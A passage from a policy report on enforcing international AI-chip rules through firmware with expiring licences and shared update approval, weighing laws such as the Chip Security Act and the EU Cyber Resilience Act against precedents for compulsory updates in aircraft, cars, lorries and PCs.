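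Foster's account is one politician's memory of private conversations about his own bill, but it fits what is publicly known, since Nvidia already offers a location tool. The industry's claim that the mandate may be infeasible also looks weak against the June version, because exporters might be able to comply with audits alone. The objection that the technology is unproven is stronger against a rulebook, which would need chips that stop working automatically after a set date, a feature Foster's account doesn't cover.

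Foster wants to go further. Before the Chip Security Act, he planned a bill that would also stop chips from starting up without a proper licence, according to Reuters. The June version left that out. He now plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If Congress passed it, American law would include something close to an operating licence, although one government would control it.

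### How long a maker must supply updates

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to supply security updates. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including components sold separately. It has no exemption for data centre equipment, so it should cover AI chips sold in Europe. It probably doesn't cover chips that a company designs only for its own data centres, because the company never puts them on the market.

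A manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which it sets according to how long it expects people to use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. The act's preamble names microprocessors among the products that often last longer and should get longer support. Buyers must be able to see the support period's end date when they buy. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release or until the support period ends, whichever is later.

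A manufacturer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €200 billion, the maximum fine would be €5 billion. Authorities can also order a product off the market.

Under the timetable adopted in 2024, most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and must give a first warning within 24 hours. Products that reach the market before December 2027 are exempt from the update duties unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Nearly all the AI chips in use today are therefore outside the act's support rules.

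Even if the act covered every chip, it would not be enough to enforce a rulebook. Its update duty concerns vulnerabilities, and lowering a compute limit doesn't fix a vulnerability. Even a flaw that lets an owner exceed the limit might not count as one, because the act mainly protects users from attackers, and here the user benefits from the flaw. The act also places no general duty on owners to install updates, and users must be able to opt out of automatic ones. Products made exclusively for defence or national security are exempt.

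The biggest difference is the fixed support period. Suppose a maker sells a chip in January 2028 and supports it for five years, but the owner uses it for eight. For ordinary security, the owner can weigh the risk of running old firmware for the last three years. Under a rulebook, other states share that risk because an unpatched flaw could let the chip be used for forbidden work, so the agreement needs updates for as long as the chip works.

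An open-ended duty would be expensive, though. If a maker released a new generation every year, five years of support would mean maintaining about five generations at once, and supporting chips for a ten-year lifetime would mean maintaining about ten. The work doesn't shrink much as old chips go out of use, because engineers have to write and test almost the same firmware for 500 chips as for 500,000.

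States could keep a fixed support period if they also decided what would happen when it ended. If the last firmware version expired on the end date, buyers would know the chip's maximum working life and could take it into account in the price. But makers would then profit from short support periods, so the law would need to set a generous minimum. Alternatively, another company could take over support. The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble encourages makers to consider releasing their source code when support ends, publicly or to a company that will continue the work. A rulebook would probably have to make the release compulsory.

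### Huawei phones and Android updates

A duty to supply updates doesn't help if a government forbids the supplier to deliver them. In May 2019, the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what others can supply to listed companies without a licence. Google, which develops the Android software used on Huawei's phones, suspended some of its business with Huawei. Owners of Huawei phones around the world risked losing Android updates because of a dispute between two governments.

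Commerce quickly issued a temporary licence that let companies continue to support existing Huawei phones for 90 days. It extended the licence several times before it expired in August 2020. The phones kept working throughout. If their firmware had been built to expire after 90 days, their owners would have depended on each extension arriving in time.

Huawei also had options that the owner of an AI chip would lack. Much of Android is open source, and Huawei could sign firmware for its own phones, so it could keep developing software without Google. A foreign owner of Nvidia chips can't sign replacement firmware, even if the code is public. An agreement could reduce this danger by requiring signatories to exempt rulebook updates from all trade sanctions. A state might still break that promise in a serious crisis, when the others would most need it to be kept.

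### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. Nvidia had designed this AI chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor at the time.

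Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that such a built-in control creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed. Reber accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the user chooses and controls them.

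Nvidia had a commercial reason to take this position, since it wanted to keep selling to China, but the security argument still deserves an answer. Someone who stole the key for operating licences could keep forbidden chips running, and blocking the delivery of licences could stop a rival's data centres. An expiring licence is a public feature, so it isn't a secret backdoor, but it has the same effect as a kill switch on an owner whose licence is refused.

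The dispute also shows that a proposed law can damage trust before it takes effect. China's regulator cited American proposals as a reason for suspicion while the Chip Security Act was still a bill. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that a tracking mandate would make American chips look as if the US government controlled them. Remarks by Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang may add to the distrust. Techkoll reports that he argued at a recent hearing that China should have access to earlier generations of technology so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure.

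### Open designs and shared approval

The flexHEG designers propose to address much of this by publishing the design and sharing the power to approve updates. A Chinese approver could refuse to sign firmware that reported on Chinese users or singled out Chinese data centres. This arrangement is much better for China than the Chip Security Act, under which the US Commerce Department alone decides what exported chips must do.

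Shared approval also answers part of Reber's objection. If a licence needs signatures from three governments, a thief has to steal three keys. But the code remains a single point of failure, because every chip on the same version has the same bugs.

Openness would also have to extend beyond the guarantee processor. China could not have settled its doubts about the H20, a proprietary chip, by reading a published design for another component. A guarantee processor could make it hard for commands to reach a hidden function inside the AI chip, but China would want its own engineers to test samples of that processor. None of the laws described here would require Nvidia or its manufacturers to give those engineers access.

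Countries with no vote on firmware updates have the most reason to object. Malaysia, for example, could inspect all the firmware in its data centres but would have no say in the next version. If the United States and China agreed on a rule that suited them both, Malaysian owners would have to install the update containing it or lose the use of their chips. A Malaysian law requiring installation would give the rule a domestic legal basis, but parliament would have little choice about passing it. A shared seat among the approvers would give such countries some say, and a permanent fallback rulebook would limit what they could lose.

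## Field record: compulsory updates in aircraft, vehicles and computers

Regulators have forced airlines, motorists and haulage companies to install updates, though nobody has yet forced the owner of an AI chip to do so. The Cyber Resilience Act puts its update duties on makers, whereas under these orders owners could lose the use of their machines. One regulator got almost every device updated in a few days. Others needed years, or had to let owners miss the deadline because the equipment wasn't available.

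### Aircraft: the A320 order

An airworthiness directive (AD) is a regulator's order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. In Europe, "no person may operate an aircraft to which an AD applies" except as the directive requires, according to the standard wording in *AD 2025-0237R1* (2025) from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency.

These orders cross borders under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. Under its Annex 8, a state that registers a new type of aircraft informs the state responsible for the design. If a safety problem appears, the design state issues mandatory instructions, and each registering state either adopts them or chooses its own measures. EASA does the design state's job for Airbus.

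On 28 November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls of its A320 family. It had been analysing a JetBlue flight on 30 October in which an A320 suddenly lost height. EASA issued its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) the same day. Airlines had to install a safe version of one flight-control computer before an aircraft's first flight on 30 November, and aircraft that missed the deadline had to stay on the ground, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). The American regulator, the FAA (2026), also issued an emergency order that day and sent it to all known American owners and operators.

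On 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the work, so over 98% had complied within about three days.

Airlines could act this fast partly because the fix already existed. According to EASA (2026), a software update had introduced the weakness, so airlines could fix newer aircraft by reversing the update. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reports that this took a few hours at most and engineers could do it between flights, though some older aircraft needed new hardware. EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order, lists version L104 of the computer as affected and L103+ as acceptable.

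An AI chip with rollback protection could not have reverted to its old code this way. The maker would have to re-release that code under a higher version number, and the approvers would have to sign it.

Annex 8 also leaves states free to disagree. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, but Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Such differences are tolerable in aviation because a stricter state mainly inconveniences its own airlines. Under an AI rulebook, a state that chose weaker measures could gain an advantage over the others.

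### Cars: the Volkswagen recall

Airlines had strong reasons to want safe flight controls, but Volkswagen owners had less reason to want their update, because cleaner air benefits everyone while the owner bears any loss of performance.

In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests. The engine ran cleanly during a test and released more nitrogen oxides on the road. In October, Germany's motor vehicle authority, the KBA, ordered a recall to remove the software. The recall covered about 2.4 million cars, according to a government answer to parliament, *Nachrüstprogramme für ältere Dieselfahrzeuge und Konsequenzen bei nicht umgerüsteten Dieselfahrzeugen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2017).

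The repair was free. In a later answer, Deutscher Bundestag's *Aktueller Stand der Rückrufe und Hardware-Nachrüstungen von Dieselfahrzeugen* (2020), the government reported that compulsory updates had cut nitrogen oxide emissions on the road by about 41%. But Autocar's *Unfixed Dieselgate-affected Volkswagens to be deregistered in Germany* describes a test in which one updated car used more fuel and emitted 6.5% more carbon dioxide. Owners also worried about faults, though Volkswagen denied any adverse effects.

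The original aim was to finish the recall by the end of 2016. This already looked unlikely when the KBA ordered it, because a part for the 1.6-litre engines would not be ready until the following September, according to Fortune's *Germany orders nationwide recall of VW’s dirty diesels* (2015). Volkswagen's Swiss importer told the Luzerner Zeitung (2018) that the recall had required more than 1,000 software versions, a few of which needed a second attempt.

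The KBA also had to approve each fix, and gave the last outstanding approval in April 2017. It allowed about eight weeks to approve an update, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Software-Updates beim Motormanagement für Dieselkraftfahrzeuge* (2018). If approving chip firmware took as long, it would use up more than half of a 90-day update lifetime.

Owners had about 18 months from the approval of the fix for their model to get the update. After that, the KBA reported any car without the update to the local registration office, which could ban it from the road. Inspectors also had to fail the car at its next regular inspection if the owner couldn't prove that it had the update. The legal basis, as KBA's *Diesel Emission Subject* explains, was a new condition the KBA had added to the models' existing approvals, so a car without the update no longer matched its approval.

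Autocar reports that 95% of the German cars had the fix by June 2018. The European Commission's *State of play of the recall actions related to NOx emissions* (2021) gives a figure for January 2021 that rounds to 100%. But the number of cars on the list had fallen from 2.46 million to 2.21 million, probably largely because some had been scrapped or couldn't be traced. The 100% therefore means nearly all the cars that the authorities could still find.

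Other European countries did worse on average. The Commission's figures, some of which date from 2019, imply a rate of about 76% outside Germany, with 47% in Poland and 44% in Romania. The United Kingdom, which treated the fix as a voluntary "service action", reached 75%. In Switzerland, where owners risked losing their registration, over 97% of cars had the update by February 2018.

Countries differ in many ways besides the penalty, so a comparison within Germany is more useful. The German government also agreed on voluntary updates with car makers, and the Commission lists both the compulsory and the voluntary updates.

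| Vehicles in Germany | Compulsory updates completed | Voluntary updates completed |
|---|---|---|
| BMW cars | 90% | 56% |
| Daimler vans | 96% | 58% |
| Daimler cars | 73% | 62% |

The rates are for different models, and many of the voluntary updates started later, so compulsion may not explain the whole gap. The gap is smaller nationally. Figures the government gave parliament in February 2020 imply that owners had completed about 91% of compulsory updates and 77% of voluntary ones.

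### Owners who refused

A few German owners held out until the authorities acted. The owner of a Škoda Yeti in Chemnitz didn't take part in the recall, and the KBA reported her in May 2018. In September the city banned her car from the road and threatened to send officials to remove the seals from its number plates. She challenged the ban and took the car off the road only in December 2019, when her separate lawsuit against Volkswagen ended.

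The dispute continued over an administrative fee of €28.73. In February 2025 the Sächsisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2025), the highest administrative court in Saxony, ruled that the city had acted lawfully. The owner had pointed out that a British authority had approved the model and had never withdrawn or changed its approval. The court replied that the authority had approved only a car without the illegal software. Germany could therefore ban the car from its roads without waiting for Britain to act.

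A Mercedes owner in Bavaria argued that a compulsory update would destroy evidence for her lawsuit against the manufacturer. Her local authority extended the deadline twice, then gave her four weeks to install the free update or deregister the car. Bavaria's highest administrative court refused to suspend the order (VGH München, *Einstweiliger Rechtsschutz*, 2022). It held that a registration office doesn't have to check whether an update works, because that is the job of the KBA, Germany's federal motor transport authority.

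Both women could take their objections to court, and enforcement moved slowly. Expiring firmware would lock a chip on its expiry date whether or not the owner had a good case, so the owner would need a ruling or an extension before then. But if courts could easily grant extensions, a state could use its own courts to keep the old rules in force.

### Lorries: the smart tachograph

A tachograph records how long a lorry driver has driven and rested. The European Union requires a newer model, the smart tachograph version 2, in heavy vehicles that carry goods or passengers across borders. It records border crossings automatically. According to *Smart Tachograph 2*, from Ireland's Road Safety Authority, inspectors can also read some of its data from the roadside as a lorry passes, then decide whether to stop the vehicle.

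The EU's smart tachograph rule is the nearest existing case to a device rule applied across borders. *Smart Tachograph 2*, from the British hauliers' association RHA, explains that the rule can also cover vehicles from outside the EU, including British ones that operate there. The EU doesn't need Britain's help to enforce the rule, because it can stop the lorries on its own roads. But owners have to install a new device, which is more work than a software update, and operators have to pay for it.

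New vehicles had to have the device from 21 August 2023. Owners of older vehicles with analogue or simple digital tachographs had until 31 December 2024 to install it, and those with the first smart version had until 18 August 2025. The European Commission estimated that each of the last two deadlines affected several hundred thousand vehicles, and calculated that owners had 16 months to meet the first and 24 months to meet the second.

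Every tachograph needs an inspection at least every two years, so owners who had 24 months to replace the device could do so at a visit they had to make anyway. For owners who had 16 months, about a third of vehicles would not have had an inspection due before the deadline, if inspections were evenly spread.

The first deadline slipped almost at once because there weren't enough tachographs. IRU's *EU Commission offers reasonable grace period given tachograph 2 shortage* (2023) reports that the Commission proposed a grace period for new vehicles until the end of 2023. Countries could then give the owners of those vehicles until August 2025 to install the device. IRU, which represents road transport companies, had asked for the delay.

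Many operators were again not ready in late 2024. On 18 December, less than two weeks before the deadline, member states agreed on a two-month "educational learning period", according to the European Commission's *Summary Report* (2025). The legal deadline stayed the same, but inspectors would not impose penalties before the end of February, as IRU's *Member States reach consensus on grace period for tachograph retrofitting* (2024) explains. *Mobility Package deadlines* (2025), from TachoSafe, a company that sells tachograph services, reports that checks began in March and warns of fines and bans on international journeys.

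IRU announced in August 2025 that EU trucking companies had met the final smart tachograph deadline, although shortages and technical problems had nearly prevented it, according to DevelopmentAid's *EU trucking companies meet smart tachograph deadline after delays*. IRU represents the companies that had to comply, and its announcement doesn't include a measured compliance rate, so the outcome is much less certain than in the Airbus or Volkswagen cases.

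The EU could tolerate lorries that missed the deadline for new tachographs because a few extra weeks with an old one did little harm. Informal tolerance would be more dangerous under an AI rulebook, since a government could be lenient with its own data centres and strict with foreign ones. The approvers could instead extend the old firmware's validity for everyone and publish the extension, so that no state gained extra time in secret.

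### Computers: certificates that expire without stopping the machine

Personal computers also check signatures when they start. Most Windows PCs do this with certificates from Microsoft, which are files that link a public key to its owner and have an expiry date. Microsoft issued the original set in 2011. Two of the certificates expired in June 2026, and a third, which covers Windows' own start-up software, expired that October.

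Microsoft had created replacements in 2023 and delivered them to most PCs through ordinary Windows updates. Some PCs first needed new firmware from their manufacturer, and PCs running unsupported versions of Windows might not receive the replacements.

According to Microsoft's guidance, a PC without the new certificates still starts and receives ordinary Windows updates, but it can no longer receive new protections for the start-up process, such as additions to the list of start-up programs it must reject. Its security therefore worsens over time, though the owner may not notice any difference. The guidance includes no figure for the share of PCs that have switched to the new certificates.

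Attackers have exploited gaps in the list of rejected programs. In 2023 the security company ESET described BlackLotus, malware that bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated PCs by installing an old Windows start-up program. Microsoft had fixed the program's flaw more than a year earlier, but PCs still accepted the old version's signature because the list didn't include it. Similarly, an AI chip left in a warehouse could still accept a flawed firmware version it had skipped.

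Microsoft has been slow to block the old programs completely, since doing so could stop some PCs from starting with their existing recovery disks. Enforcing AI rules through firmware would require accepting more disruption, because if expired firmware kept working with slightly worse security, as these PCs do, an owner who preferred the old rules could ignore the deadline.

### CrowdStrike: one bad version everywhere

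Fast updates also spread mistakes quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a file of detection rules to Windows computers around the world. One of the new rules needed 21 inputs, but the program that ran it supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included ones that airlines, banks and hospitals relied on. Many of the crashed computers could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the Windows machines that ran CrowdStrike's software were back online by 29 July.

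Cautious customers could run an older version of CrowdStrike's main program, but this didn't protect them because the file of detection rules went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, so that a mistake should show up on a small group of machines first.

The makers of AI chips would want to release firmware in stages too. Every state could update the same small share of its chips first, perhaps 1% for the first week, and then the rest, so that no state gained an advantage. The old version would have to stay valid until the trial was over so that owners could return to it if the new one failed.

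### What separates high from low compliance

| Case | Who required the update | Time allowed | Penalty for not updating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A320 flight controls | EASA, the FAA and other regulators | About two days | Aircraft cannot fly | Over 98% in about three days |
| Volkswagen diesels in Germany | KBA | About 18 months from approval of the fix | Failed inspection, then a ban from the road | 95% by June 2018, and almost all traceable cars by January 2021 |
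| Volkswagen diesels in the UK | Nobody | No deadline | None | 75% in the Commission's 2021 overview |
| Smart tachographs | European Union | 16 or 24 months for older vehicles | Fines and loss of cross-border work | No official compliance rate |
| Secure Boot certificates | Microsoft | About three years | No new start-up protections | No rate in Microsoft's guidance |
| CrowdStrike file | CrowdStrike, automatically | None | Customers could not refuse | About 8.5 million crashes before withdrawal |

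The prospect of losing the use of a device seems to matter most in getting owners to install an update. Volkswagen's fix was free in both Germany and the United Kingdom, but a quarter of the British cars still didn't have it. Making a fix free removes one excuse for delay, but it does little to persuade an owner who thinks the update will make the machine worse.

A penalty only works if the authorities know whom to penalise. Aviation regulators know who operates each airliner, and the KBA could give a registration office the identification number of every car that had missed the recall. Second-hand cars that move between countries are harder to track, which may be one reason for the low rates in Poland and Romania. Most AI chips are like airliners in this respect, because large, well-known companies own them.

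Regular inspections catch owners who ignore letters, but slowly. Most German cars are inspected every two years, so an owner whose car passed just before the deadline could go almost two years without another check. A chip that had to prove its firmware version to get each 90-day licence would be checked much more often.

Owners also can't install a fix before it is available. Late parts and approvals held up the Volkswagen recall, and device shortages delayed the tachographs. The KBA therefore started each Volkswagen owner's 18 months only when the fix was ready. An expiry date written into a chip's firmware would stay the same unless the approvers extended it.

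### Why AI chips would be harder

Most of these owners wanted a safe, working device, and even the Volkswagen owners who refused the update had little to gain by refusing. None was a state trying to gain an advantage over a rival. They also lived under a government that could fine them or take away their number plates, and no authority has that power over the United States or China. The Chicago Convention doesn't apply to military aircraft, but military data centres would be among the most important places to check under an AI agreement.

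Vehicles also have to appear in public to be useful. An airliner lands at airports, and a lorry drives past inspectors. An AI chip can do all its work inside one closed building. High compliance rates among cars and aircraft are therefore not evidence of compliance among machines that no regulator knows exist.

A compliance rate of 99% would be excellent for a car recall but could still be too low for an update to the AI chips' rulebook. A few cars or lorries that are updated late do little harm because they are scattered among many owners, whereas outdated AI chips could all belong to one state. If 1% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents kept the old rules and worked together at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they could exceed a limit of 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in less than two days.

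Each of these cases also involved a single change. Airlines made theirs over one weekend with software they already had, while German motorists took several years. Firmware with a 90-day update lifetime would need about four new versions a year for as long as the agreement lasted, and this record contains no evidence that makers, regulators and owners could sustain that pace.
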